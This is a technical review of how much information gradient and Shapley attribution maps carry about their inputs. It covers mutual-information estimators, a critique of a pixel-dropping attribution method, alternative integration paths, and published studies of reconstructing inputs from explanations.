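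Adding noise makes the information finite, but the noise level then determines the answer. If brightness follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the map copies it with normal noise of standard deviation σ, then

I(X;Z) = ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²)

Noise at a tenth of s gives 3.3 bits, and noise at a hundredth of s gives 6.6 bits. Goldfeld and colleagues avoided an arbitrary choice by building the noise into the network's own computation. A classifier of handwritten digits made about 50 validation errors with no noise or with a noise level of 0.1, but about 2,200 with a level of 0.5. Estimation still took many samples. In one experiment, their theory required 4 billion to guarantee an error below about 0.8, though they found 4 million to be enough in practice.

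Attribution methods have no such natural noise level unless they sample at random, as SmoothGrad does. If pixel values are continuous, the mutual information between map and input is usually infinite for Integrated Gradients and finite for SmoothGrad with 50 random samples, regardless of what the maps look like.

### Estimators

**Nearest-neighbour estimators** use the distances between samples. The best known, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published in 2004, starts from N pairs of an image and its map. For each pair i, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest other pair, where the distance between two pairs is the larger of their image distance and their map distance. It then counts how many other images, nₓ(i), and how many other maps, n_z(i), are closer than that. The estimate in nats is

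Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − (1/N) Σᵢ [ψ(nₓ(i) + 1) + ψ(n_z(i) + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If similar images have similar maps, the counts are small and the estimate is high.

If the map is an exact copy of the input, both counts are k − 1 and the formula reduces to ψ(N) − ψ(k). With 10,000 records and k = 3, that is 8.29 nats whatever the records contain, as long as no distances tie. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) used the estimator to check how much information survives when a user simplifies a model's input features before explaining a prediction. The data described the handwriting of medieval copyists with 10 measurements. When the measurements were left unchanged, the estimate was 8.80, which the paper interpreted as the entropy of the features. But if the measurements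 are continuous, the true information is infinite, and the estimate probably reflects the number of records and the choice of k.

**The Barber–Agakov bound** uses a trained decoder, a model that assigns a probability q(x|z) to each image given its map:

I(X;Z) ≥ H(X) + E[log q(X|Z)]

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) gives a short proof. If q(x|z) is the true conditional probability p(x|z), the right-hand side equals the mutual information. Any other q lowers the average by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative. For the single pixel whose map flips its colour 10 per cent of the time, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, and a decoder that uses a flip rate of 20 per cent gives a bound of 0.48 bits.

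For photographs, H(X) is unknown, but it is the same for every attribution method, so researchers can compare methods by the average log probability that their decoders assign to the inputs. The comparison depends on the quality of the decoders, because a method might score higher if its maps are easier to decode, even if they don't contain more information.

**InfoNCE** avoids the need for H(X). *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) derives it from the Barber–Agakov bound. A network called a critic gives a number T(x,z) to each combination of an image and a map, and learns to give high numbers to true pairs. For a batch of K pairs,

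I(X;Z) ≥ E[(1/K) Σᵢ log( e^T(xᵢ,zᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,zⱼ)) )]

The sum in the denominator includes the true pair, so the fraction can't exceed K and the estimate can't exceed log K. If two methods both produce maps that share far more information than that with their inputs, a well-trained critic gives both about log K, and the estimates no longer show the difference between them.

InfoNCE underestimates the information even when the true value is below this ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) proved a tighter limit in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*. If the true information is 2 bits, InfoNCE can give at most 1.19 bits with a batch of 4, even though the ceiling is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and at most 1.93 bits with a batch of 64. They argue that InfoNCE should not count as a valid estimator of mutual information.

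MINE, another popular estimator, also trains a critic, but its estimate has no built-in upper limit. It takes the average of the critic's score T over true pairs and subtracts the logarithm of the average of e^T over mismatched pairs. The second average is hard to estimate because a few very rare mismatched pairs can dominate it, and a sample will probably not include them.

### How much information a sample can guarantee

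McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that a related limit applies to all estimators. Consider any procedure that turns N samples into a lower bound on mutual information, and suppose that the bound is correct with probability at least 0.99 whatever the data distribution. If N is at least 50, then with probability at least 0.96 the bound is no higher than

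2 ln N + 5 nats

The proof works like the birthday paradox. A sample of N images will usually contain no repeats, whether it comes from an enormous collection or from one of about 150 × N² images, so we can't tell from the sample which collection it came from. A bound that is correct for every distribution has to allow for the smaller collection, whose entropy is at most about 2 ln N + 5, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. For continuous data, the mutual information is the highest value that any binning can give, so the same limit applies.

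With 100 images, the most that such a procedure can guarantee is 14.2 nats, or about 20 bits. With a million images, it is 47 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 9 × 10¹³ images. These amounts are small compared with the 1.2 million bits in an uncompressed 224 by 224 photograph.

The theorem does not rule out accurate estimates that rest on assumptions about the data. McAllester and Stratos suggest training one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from Z, then subtracting the second model's average loss from the first's. This difference estimates the mutual information but is neither an upper nor a lower bound on it. They tested the method on correlated normal variables with 128 dimensions and a true value of 106.3 nats, using batches of 128 samples. It gave 104.2 nats, compared with 34.6 for MINE and 4.85, or ln 128, for InfoNCE. However, they had tuned every estimator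 against the known answer, which isn't possible for real attribution maps because their true value is unknown.

Simple counting has the same kind of limit. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) estimates the entropy of random binary vectors from their frequencies in 1,000 samples. The true entropy grows steadily with vector length, but the estimate starts to drop below it at about 8 dimensions and levels off at log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits.

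### Benchmarks on images

To test an estimator on images, researchers need pairs of images whose mutual information they already know. They can pair images that have nothing in common except their class. If all ten digits are equally likely, two random pictures of the same handwritten digit share ln 10, or about 2.3, nats. Researchers can also generate simple shapes from a few related random numbers.

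*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) pairs 50,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection by class and by brightness. It also pairs photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection by class, after a neural network has reduced each photograph to 16 numbers. *Discrete Bridges for Mutual Information Estimation* (Zabarianska, Kholkin and colleagues, 2026) uses black-and-white images of rectangles and trains each estimator on 100,000 samples. The table gives each estimator's error at the highest true mutual information in each test. NWJ is closely related to MINE, and the diffusion-based methods adapt the technique behind many image generators.

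| Images | True value (nats) | MINE error | NWJ error | Diffusion-based error | Nearest-neighbour error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, same digit | 2.3 | 0.40 | 1.36 | 0.51 | Too slow to run |
| MNIST, related brightness | 5 | 2.30 | 3.49 | 0.93 | Too slow to run |
| CIFAR-10 reduced to 16 numbers, same class | 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Rectangles, 32 by 32 pixels | 8 | 4.22 | 5.45 | 0.45 | Not tested |

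On raw pixels, MINE underestimated the higher values by about half. The diffusion-based methods did better there, but they are not reliable at low values. On rectangles with a true value of 1, the method of Zabarianska and colleagues gave 0.50, while MINE and NWJ gave 0. In a separate test without images, Zabarianska and colleagues ran InfoNCE with batches of 512, and it gave about 6.2 nats, close to its ceiling of ln 512, whether the true value was 17, 42 or 85.

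Some results from 2025 are more encouraging, though they involve small amounts of information. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports an estimate of 3.13 ± 0.12 bits for pairs of distorted digits whose true mutual information was 3.3 bits. In *Multimodal Datasets with Controllable Mutual Information* (2025), estimates for ten sets of 10,000 image pairs followed the true value as it rose from 0.03 to 1.39.

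None of these tests closely resembles attribution. The paired images share at most a few nats, whereas an attribution map is computed from the image itself and may share thousands of bits with it. Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing images before estimating mutual information, which explains the tiny errors on CIFAR-10. This works when the compressed version keeps everything the two images share. Compressing an attribution map could discard much of its information about the image, and more for one attribution method than for another.

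### What Róisín Luo and colleagues measured

Róisín Luo and colleagues compared attribution methods on 100 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and reported higher mutual information for their own method. They give the random seed used to choose the images, but they don't specify an estimator, a number of bins or a noise level, and they don't provide code.

Their theory suggests pixel-level information, since they derive their bound for single pixels and single scores. They also average the information over images, which makes sense if each image has its own pixel-level value. Dataset-level information would not need this step because it is already an average over images.

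The reported values also differ between methods, so they probably come from pixel histograms, or else from an estimate on whole images that depends on undisclosed settings. With 100 equally likely images and a different map for each, the dataset-level information would instead be ln 100, or 4.6 nats, for every noiseless method, so the plain gradient would have exactly the same value as Integrated Gradients.

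The derivation assumes that pixels are independent. If they were, and each score depended only on its own pixel, dataset-level information would equal pixel-level information times the number of pixels, and both would rank methods in the same order. But pixels in photographs are not independent, and with deep networks a score can depend on many pixels. Multiplying can then greatly overestimate the dataset-level information. For example, suppose a dataset contains one all-white and one all-black image, each with 16 pixels, and the map copies the image. Each score gives 1 bit of information about its pixel across the dataset, so multiplying by 16 gives 16 bits. The true dataset-level information is 1 bit, because the map only has to distinguish two images.

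If the reported values are pixel-level, the corrected version of the bound by Róisín Luo and colleagues applies to guessing one pixel's brightness from its score, not to identifying the image. Their ranking of methods may also depend on the number of bins, as the ranking of the two maps of the half-white image did.

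## How does the choice of sampled images change what a gradient map tells about its input?

Róisín Luo and colleagues write the map that gradient integration produces as

z = E[ |∇f(x̂, y)| ], with each x̂ drawn from a sampling distribution q(x)

where x̂ is an altered copy of the image x, f(x̂, y) is the model's score for the true category y, and the bars stand for the absolute value at each pixel. The choice of q affects how much the map reveals about x. It also affects which of the model's behaviour the map describes, because the gradients come from the altered copies and not from x itself.

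### Noise, brightness and pixel dropping

Luo and colleagues compare three ways to make the copies:

- SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise, so x̂ = x + ε.
- Integrated Gradients with a black baseline scales the brightness, so x̂ = αx with α between 0 and 1.
- Their own method turns a random selection of pixels black.

Pixel dropping works as follows:

1. Choose a dropping probability p and a number of samples n. Luo and colleagues use 0.7 and 50 for the maps they display.
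2. Go through the image pixel by pixel, setting each one to zero with probability p and otherwise leaving it alone.
3. Compute the gradient of the score for the true category at the resulting image.
4. Take the absolute value of the gradient at every pixel.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are n maps, and average them.

A pixel that is black in a sampled image still gets a score from that image, because the gradient measures how a small change to the pixel would affect the model's output.

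The three schemes can give very different maps when a model is saturated, meaning that its output no longer responds to further evidence. Take f(x₁, x₂) = min(1.5, x₁ + x₂) at the input (1, 1). The sum is 2, which is above the cap, so the plain gradient is (0, 0). Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.15 brings the sum below 1.5 in about 1 per cent of samples, so the average map is (0.01, 0.01). Brightness scaling gives (0.75, 0.75), because the sum stays under the cap until α reaches 0.75. Dropping features with probability 0.7 gives (0.91, 0.91), because only the 9 per cent of samples that keep both features are saturated. The plain gradient correctly describes the effect of tiny changes to the input, while the other maps average gradients over different sets of larger changes.

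### The argument for sampling natural images

Luo and colleagues argue that the best sampling distribution is that of natural images. They look for the q that maximizes the mutual information between the input and the averaged map. Writing ẑ for the map from a single sample, they apply Jensen's inequality to get

I(x; E[ẑ]) ≤ E[I(x; ẑ)]

They then maximize the right-hand side instead of the left, and state that the solution is q = p, where p here means the distribution of natural images.

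The inequality relies on mutual information being convex, but it is convex in the channel, the rule that gives the probability of each map for each input. Convexity therefore applies to mixing channels. If someone picks one of ten maps at random and shows it without saying which it is, the viewer learns no more than the average of what the ten maps convey separately. Averaging the scores of the ten maps is a different operation, and it can raise the information.

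Suppose X is a single feature, normally distributed with mean 10 and variance 1, and the model is f(x) = x²/2, whose gradient is x. Adding noise ε of unit variance to the input gives the gradient x + ε, which is a noisy reading of X. (It is practically never negative, so taking absolute values makes no difference.) One reading carries ½ ln(1 + 1) = 0.35 nats of information about X. The mean of ten independent readings has a tenth of the noise variance and carries ½ ln(1 + 10) = 1.20 nats, which is more than the 0.35 nats the inequality allows.

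Pixel dropping provides another counterexample. In the product model with two coin-flip features, the gradient at a sample is the sampled input with its entries swapped. With a dropping probability of 0.7, a feature equal to 1 appears in only 30 per cent of samples, so the gradient at one sample carries 0.34 bits about the input. Over 50 samples, such a feature almost certainly appears at least once, so the average gradient carries almost all of the 2 bits.

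The rest of the argument would fail even if the inequality held. The right-hand side would be an upper limit on the information in the averaged map, and raising an upper limit doesn't necessarily raise the quantity it limits. The right-hand side is also a weighted average over ways of altering the image, so it is highest when all the weight goes to the alteration with the largest value. This gives no reason to prefer a distribution as broad as that of natural images.

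Taken literally, the proposed optimum minimizes explanation certainty. If the samples are natural images drawn independently of the input, the average gradient depends only on the model and the label y. Every image with the same label then gets the same map, up to random variation unrelated to the image. Explanation certainty takes the label as given, so the map adds no information about the input. In the coin-flip example, averaging over all four possible inputs gives (½, ½) whatever the input was, so the map provides 0 bits, compared with 2 bits for the plain gradient.

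On a looser reading, the samples should resemble natural images as a group, while each still depends on its own input. The plain gradient matches natural images perfectly as a group because its only sample is the natural image itself, and independent draws match them perfectly too. In the coin-flip example, however, the plain gradient's map carries 2 bits and the map from independent draws carries 0, so how closely the samples match natural images can't determine how much information the map carries.

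A gradient map can still retain information about its input when the sampling uses natural images. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) describes an existing method, Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the data. The map still depends on the input because every straight path ends there and the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between input and baseline. For the coin-flip product, the scores are (0.375, 0.375) for the input (1, 1), (−0.375, 0.125) for (0, 1), (0.125, −0.375) for (1, 0) and (−0.125, −0.125) for (0, 0). All four maps differ, so they carry 2 bits about the input, compared with 0.81 bits for Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline.

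### The experiments on pixel dropping

To see which samples a network represents similarly to natural photographs, Róisín Luo and colleagues passed 1,000 samples per method through a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, varying the noise level and the pixel-dropping probability from 0.1 to 0.9. They then projected the network's representations just before the final layer onto two dimensions. In their reading of the plot, brightness-scaled and pixel-dropped images lie close to natural photographs, while noisy images do not.

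The projection compares only the directions of the internal representations, and two dimensions can hide large differences. If the plot is accurate, brightness-scaled images align well with natural images and noisy images align badly, so the theory predicts that Integrated Gradients has more mutual information with the input than SmoothGrad. Luo and colleagues found the reverse on all eight networks they tested. They suggest that this is because brightness-scaled samples lack diversity, but their derivation doesn't include diversity.

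Another experiment varied the dropping probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Mutual information, plotted on an axis from 0.05 to 0.25 nats, peaked at dropping probabilities between 0.6 and 0.8. Luo and colleagues report the same pattern for other architectures. The peak also fits the theory poorly, because the most natural sample is the untouched photograph, which has a dropping probability of 0.

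The average length of the gradient, which they call network activation, peaked in the same range. They call the rise counter-intuitive and do not explain what causes it. Saturation is a plausible cause, because removing a feature in the capped model above brings the slope back. But a longer gradient is not in itself more informative, since multiplying every score by ten makes the gradient ten times as long without changing what anyone could infer from it.

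The main comparison used 100 ImageNet images. The table, based on the labels on the bar chart, gives the mutual information of each method's maps as a multiple of the value for Integrated Gradients.

| Network | SmoothGrad | Pixel dropping |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| VGG16 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| ResNet18 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| ResNet50 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
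| Wide ResNet50 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.9 | 5.5 |

Pixel dropping ranks first on every network, though only narrowly on AlexNet. The absolute values are small. The chart's axis ends at 0.26 nats (0.38 bits), far below the 4.6 nats needed to identify one image among 100. This further suggests that the values describe single pixels.

Luo and colleagues name the plain gradient as a third baseline, but their bar chart omits it. They compare it by eye, on photographs of a red fox, a coffeepot, a goldfinch and a goldfish. The only numerical comparison comes from the curve of mutual information against dropping probability, where a probability of 0 gives the plain gradient. On ResNet50, dropping 60 to 80 per cent of the pixels gave more mutual information than the plain gradient did.

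This comparison measures only mutual information, which pixel dropping was meant to raise. Luo and colleagues also searched for the dropping probability that maximized it, but report no such search for SmoothGrad's noise level. Without a faithfulness test, the results don't show whether the more informative maps better identify the pixels the network uses.

In their last experiment, Luo and colleagues tested what happens when a network learns to ignore the alterations. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 on 5,000 batches of eight images, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3 and scaling brightness by factors of 0.1 to 0.9. The SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps then looked worse. Luo and colleagues conclude that these methods fail when training has made the network insensitive to the images the methods sample.

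But the test was one-sided, because the fine-tuning covered the alterations that SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients use and left out the random black pixels that the paper's own method uses. A network fine-tuned on images with those pixels might well produce worse pixel-dropping maps. Fine-tuning also changes the model, and a faithful map should change with it. Without a faithfulness test before and after fine-tuning, there is no way to tell whether a changed map is a failed explanation or an accurate explanation of a different network.

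### Do unnatural samples spoil the map?

The worry behind the theory is still reasonable, because a network's gradients on images unlike its training data may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary ones. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that SmoothGrad's noise can push pixel values outside the valid range. On a scale from 0 to 1, this happens half the time for a black pixel, but less than 0.1 per cent of the time for a mid-grey one if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15. The paper reports that up to 12.6 per cent of values were out of range, and that almost every map had some.

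Pixel dropping keeps every value in range, but it doesn't produce natural images either. A 224 by 224 photograph that has lost 70 per cent of its pixels is a scatter of about 15,000 coloured dots on black. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels skews a network's predictions towards unrelated classes and hinders its use of the pixels that remain. With LIME, a popular method that explains a prediction by removing parts of the image, the explanations were indistinguishable from random ones. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical scan in which masking unimportant regions pushed the prediction towards "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. A network may not process the remaining pixels in its usual way, even though people can recognize an object from a fifth of its pixels, as Luo and colleagues point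 out in support of their method.

Unnatural samples may also help make averaging useful. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues observe that the noise level recommended for SmoothGrad moves many samples across the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and significantly lowers accuracy. They suggest that SmoothGrad works because it collects gradients from the steep region around that boundary. Their alternative adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image.

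One test used 256 images of handwritten digits pasted onto photographs and scored each map by how well its attributions correlated with the changes in output when features were removed. The plain gradient averaged 0.341, SmoothGrad 0.347 and noisy weights 0.364. Combining noisy weights with noisy images gave the highest average, 0.370. If noisy images were harmful in themselves, adding them to the weight noise should have lowered the score. These differences are all small compared with the standard deviation across images, which was about 0.15.

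Averaging over altered images can't remove all the variation that comes from a network's random starting weights. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 copies of a ResNet18 from different starting weights on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They divided the size of the average map by the size of the variation between copies. This ratio was 0.59 for the plain gradient, 0.70 for Integrated Gradients and 0.68 for SmoothGrad applied on top of Integrated Gradients. All three are below 1, so the variation between copies was larger than the average map. Woerl and colleagues note that a method with a low ratio may still describe an individual network well, since networks trained from different starting weights may really use different features.

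Sampling also determines which details of the image the map can show. According to *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, 2024), taking a gradient amplifies the attribution of fine detail, and perturbing the input reduces it. The choice of perturbation can even change the gradient's sign. Taking absolute values hides these sign changes. A feature whose slope is +1 in half the samples and −1 in the other half has a signed average of 0 but an absolute average of 1. According to *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024), more noise trades fidelity for stability. The map depends less on chance variation in training but is further from the actual network's gradient.

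### Newer integration paths

Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a black image to the input, and researchers have proposed many other routes. The pixel scores from any smooth route with the same baseline sum to the same total, so the routes differ only in how they divide that total among the pixels. Some routes are designed to pass only through realistic images, so comparing the faithfulness scores of different routes helps to show whether realistic images matter.

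*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods, including two that use a generative model to keep the samples realistic. Those two, Enhanced Integrated Gradients (EIG) and Manifold Integrated Gradients (MIG), take samples along a path through the compressed codes of a network trained to reconstruct images. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. The paper's own method adds the image's dominant patterns first and its fine texture last.

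Their main score combines the deletion test with an insertion test, which adds pixels in order of importance instead of removing them. It is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better. The table gives the results for ResNet18.

| Route | ImageNet | Pet breeds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.159 | 0.379 | 0.177 |
| Realistic images (EIG) | 0.150 | 0.342 | 0.187 |
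| Realistic images (MIG) | 0.160 | 0.359 | 0.174 |
| Blurred to sharp | 0.312 | 0.546 | 0.263 |
| Dominant patterns first | 0.342 | 0.521 | 0.253 |

Kim and colleagues tested three networks on each of the three datasets. MIG beat the straight line in only two of the nine combinations, by less than 0.003 each time, and EIG beat it in three. The two routes that add detail gradually, without any model of natural images, did far better on ResNet18. This is evidence against naturalness mattering most, but the test does not isolate naturalness, because a generative model may also reconstruct photographs badly. Martino and Tschiatschek note that in their own version of MIG, even the endpoints are reconstructions rather than the original images.

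Martino and Tschiatschek's benchmark of 1,001 ImageNet images includes SmoothGrad, whose samples are clearly unnatural. SmoothGrad scored better than Integrated Gradients for both insertion (higher is better) and deletion (lower is better) on ResNet-18 and Inception-v3. On ResNet-18, SmoothGrad scored 0.477 for insertion and 0.122 for deletion, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.415 and 0.178. The method that samples blurred images did best of the established methods, with 0.563 and 0.096 on ResNet-18. However, the test replaces missing pixels with blurred ones, which Martino and Tschiatschek point out may favour this method.

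A more extreme case is SIGMA, from Henry, Ruget and colleagues' *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*. It starts at the input and adds random changes that lower the network's confidence until it falls below 1 per cent. People can still recognize the resulting noisy images, but the network can't. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Henry and colleagues measured how quickly confidence recovers as the highest-scoring regions are revealed. SIGMA scored 0.60 on ResNet50, compared with 0.53 for Integrated Gradients. On a vision transformer, SIGMA scored 0.75 and Integrated Gradients 0.76.

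Henry and colleagues attribute much of the noise in Integrated Gradients to saturation. The model's confidence often rises early on the straight line and then levels off, but the method keeps adding gradients from the flat stretch. For one image of a ladybird, they split the gradients along SIGMA's route into two groups. Gradients from the stretch where confidence was changing scored 0.92 on the same test, compared with 0.69 for those from the flat stretch and 0.42 for a random ordering of pixels. Whether the samples come from where the model's confidence is changing may therefore matter more than whether they look like photographs.

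The straight line also works poorly for dark objects. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, as input times gradient does. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) show a photograph of black jets in which the method assigns little importance to the jets, although the network is classifying them. Their method follows a path that avoids steep regions of the model as far as possible. On Pascal VOC photographs, it did better than the other methods they tested, both in how far the predicted probability fell after they masked the top-ranked pixels and in the log-odds that remained.

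Drawing more samples does not always bring in new images. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that averaging over baselines chosen at random along the straight line from the original baseline to the input is the same as keeping the original baseline and giving more weight to gradients near the input. The sampled images still lie on that line, and only their weights change. For the product model at (3, 2), choosing the baselines uniformly changes the scores from (3, 3) to (2, 2).

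Higher insertion and deletion scores are also limited evidence of faithfulness, because an altered image can produce the same output through a different internal computation, as *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out. None of these benchmarks includes pixel dropping, so it is unknown whether the method would lead on them as it does in mutual information.

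## How much of an input can be recovered from its explanation?

A practical way to test how well a map identifies its input is to give the map to someone who has never seen the input and measure how much of the input they can reconstruct. Privacy researchers run this test because an explanation can reach people who should not see the data behind it. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Xinjian Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2022) describes companies that send explanations to outside firms for analysis and customers who share theirs on social media. A refused loan applicant who posts their scores may not realise that the scores could reveal their income.

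### What a reconstruction proves

A decoder is any rule that turns a map Z into a guess X̂ of the input X. Since the guess depends on the input only through the map, the data-processing inequality gives I(X;X̂) ≤ I(X;Z). Accurate guesses therefore prove that the map carries information about the input, and Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on how much. If a map could belong to any of 1,000 equally likely people and a decoder identifies the right one half the time, at most 5.98 of the original 9.97 bits of uncertainty remain, so the map must carry at least 3.98 bits about the person's identity.

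A failed reconstruction proves much less than a successful one, because the decoder may miss information that the explanation contains. In *Evaluation of Feature Inference Risk from Explainable AI metrics*, Toma and Kikuchi give an example with ten records of four features each. They fitted a linear regression to five of the records and tried to recover the other five from their Shapley values. A linear decoder recovered every feature with zero error, so the Shapley values held complete information about the inputs. A decision tree using the same values was off by 1.00 on average, although most of the features it had to recover were between 0 and 2.

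A success also needs a baseline, because the model's prediction may already reveal part of the input. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, define the leakage due to an explanation as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

where M is any measure of the success of attacker A, o is the model's output, e is the explanation, K is the attacker's background knowledge and Q is the number of queries the attacker may make. Only the explanation should differ between the two terms. Oksuz and colleagues observe that many studies also change the attack method, so their results don't isolate what the explanation contributed.

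The equivalent in information theory is I(X;Z|Ŷ), the information the map adds about the input for someone who already knows the output. In the product model with two coin-flip features, the plain gradient adds 1.19 bits to the 0.81 bits the output provides. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline adds nothing, because the output determines its map.

### The information in one Shapley value

Xinjian Luo and colleagues derive a formula for how much one Shapley value reveals about its own feature. Exact Shapley values take too long to compute for most models, so commercial services often estimate them from a random sample of the orders in which features could arrive. With all the other features held fixed, the estimate for a feature x is

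s = g(x) + ε

where g(x) is the exact Shapley value and ε is the sampling noise. Let σ_s² be the variance of s and σ_ε² the variance of the noise, and assume that both s and ε follow normal distributions. A normal variable with variance σ² has a differential entropy of ½ log₂(2πeσ²). Before anyone knows x, the uncertainty about s is ½ log₂(2πeσ_s²). Once x is known, only the noise is uncertain, which leaves ½ log₂(2πeσ_ε²). The mutual information is the difference:

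I(x;s) = ½ log₂(σ_s²/σ_ε²)

If the Shapley value has four times the variance of the noise, it carries 1 bit about the feature. A ratio of 16 gives 2 bits, and a ratio of 1 gives none.

It is reasonable to assume that the noise is normal, since the estimate averages over many random orders. There is less reason to assume this of the Shapley values themselves, although Xinjian Luo and colleagues tested values from two datasets on Google's service and found no significant departure from normality. If the noise is normal but the values are not, the formula gives an upper limit on the mutual information, because a normal distribution has the highest entropy for its variance. For example, an explanation can reveal at most 1 bit about a yes-or-no feature, but the formula's result grows without limit as the noise shrinks.

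Holding the other features fixed matters more. Suppose the two features of the product model are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the reference input is zero. Both Shapley values are then x₁x₂/2, which is positive when the features have the same sign. The values vary and have no noise, so the formula gives infinite information. But the first value is equally likely to be positive whether the first feature is +1 or −1, so on its own it carries 0 bits about that feature. Someone who also knows the second feature can work out the first exactly.

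Xinjian Luo and colleagues conclude that an adversary can always learn something about a feature as long as its Shapley value is meaningful. They argue that the adversary would learn nothing only if σ_s² = σ_ε², which would mean that the value varies only through noise and so explains nothing. Their conclusion is right when the other features are fixed. When the other features vary, a meaningful value may reveal nothing about its own feature, as in the example with signs. The explanation still reveals something about the input as a whole, which in that example is whether the two signs match.

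### Recovering records from Shapley values

For linear regression, the recovery can be exact. If the model is f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, then adding feature i changes the output by βᵢ(xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ), where x⁰ᵢ is the feature's reference value. The change is the same whichever features are already present, so the Shapley value is

sᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ), which gives xᵢ = x⁰ᵢ + sᵢ/βᵢ

In a linear model where income has a weight of 2 and a reference value of 30, a Shapley value of 10 means an income of 35. Toma and Kikuchi prove that a linear decoder can learn this relationship without error from slightly more examples than there are features. A feature with a weight of zero always has a Shapley value of zero, so it can't be recovered from its own score. In their experiments on three public datasets, explanations of linear models revealed the most about the inputs, but some error remained when there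 were few examples to learn from. They attribute this error to the software's use of approximate Shapley values.

Xinjian Luo and colleagues tested more complex models with explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They used six real datasets, including census and credit-card records, and scaled every feature to the range 0 to 1. Their first decoder learned from 100 example records from the same population, and its estimates were off by about 0.10 on average. A second decoder had no such records and left out the features it could not estimate reliably. By their summary, it estimated at least 30 per cent of features, with an average error of 0.14.

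The most detailed comparison uses explanations of a neural network trained on the census data. The average error in reconstructing a record was 0.077 from Shapley values, 0.153 from DeepLIFT (which compares a network's activity on the input with its activity on a reference input) and 0.188 from LIME. Guessing each record at random from the population gave 0.193. Always guessing the median of each feature would do at least as well, but its error must be at least half that, or 0.097, because two random draws can't be further apart on average than the sum of their distances from the median. Reconstruction from Shapley values is therefore better than guessing the median. Reconstruction from LIME and DeepLIFT may not be, though this could be because the decoder suited Shapley values better. None of these comparisons includes a decoder that sees only the prediction, so they don't measure the leakage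 due to the explanation alone.

Features that mattered more to the model were easier to recover. In a synthetic dataset with three important features out of twelve, the errors were 0.04 to 0.06 for those three and 0.12 to 0.13 for the other nine. This fits the formula, since the Shapley value of an unimportant feature hardly varies beyond the noise.

The formula does not predict well how much recovery improves when the noise falls. In a test on tree-based models, Xinjian Luo and colleagues reduced the sampling error from a fifth of the range of the Shapley values to zero. The formula's value would become infinite at zero error, but the share of features the second decoder could estimate rose only from 47 to 48 per cent on the credit-card data, and from 47 to 51 per cent on hospital records. The type of model made more difference. On bank marketing data, the decoder estimated 88 to 98 per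 cent of features when the model was a neural network, depending on the service, and 34 to 60 per cent when it used gradient-boosted trees.

These experiments also show that high explanation certainty does not guarantee accurate recovery in practice. Xinjian Luo and colleagues found no two records with the same Shapley values, so without noise, explanation certainty within that set of records would be 1. The decoders still made substantial errors because they had to estimate records they had never seen instead of looking them up in a list.

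### Recovering images from saliency maps

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, trained decoders to reconstruct photographs of faces, either from a classifier's prediction alone or from the prediction and an explanation map. A separate network then tried to identify the person in the reconstruction.

Adding a map made correct identification up to 33 times as frequent when the classifier's task was to recognise emotions, but at most 2.4 times as frequent when the task was to recognise celebrities. The baselines help explain this gap, because scores for 1,000 named people contain much more information about whose face it is than scores for six emotions.

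Part of the gain may come from better decoders and not from the maps. Zhao and colleagues also tested classifiers that gave no explanation. They estimated a map from the classifier's output and used it in the reconstruction, which made identification up to 2.15 times as frequent. By the data-processing inequality, a map computed from the output can't add information about the photograph, so the decoder that used only the prediction must have missed information the prediction already contained. Even a comparison with the right baseline can therefore overstate what an explanation leaks.

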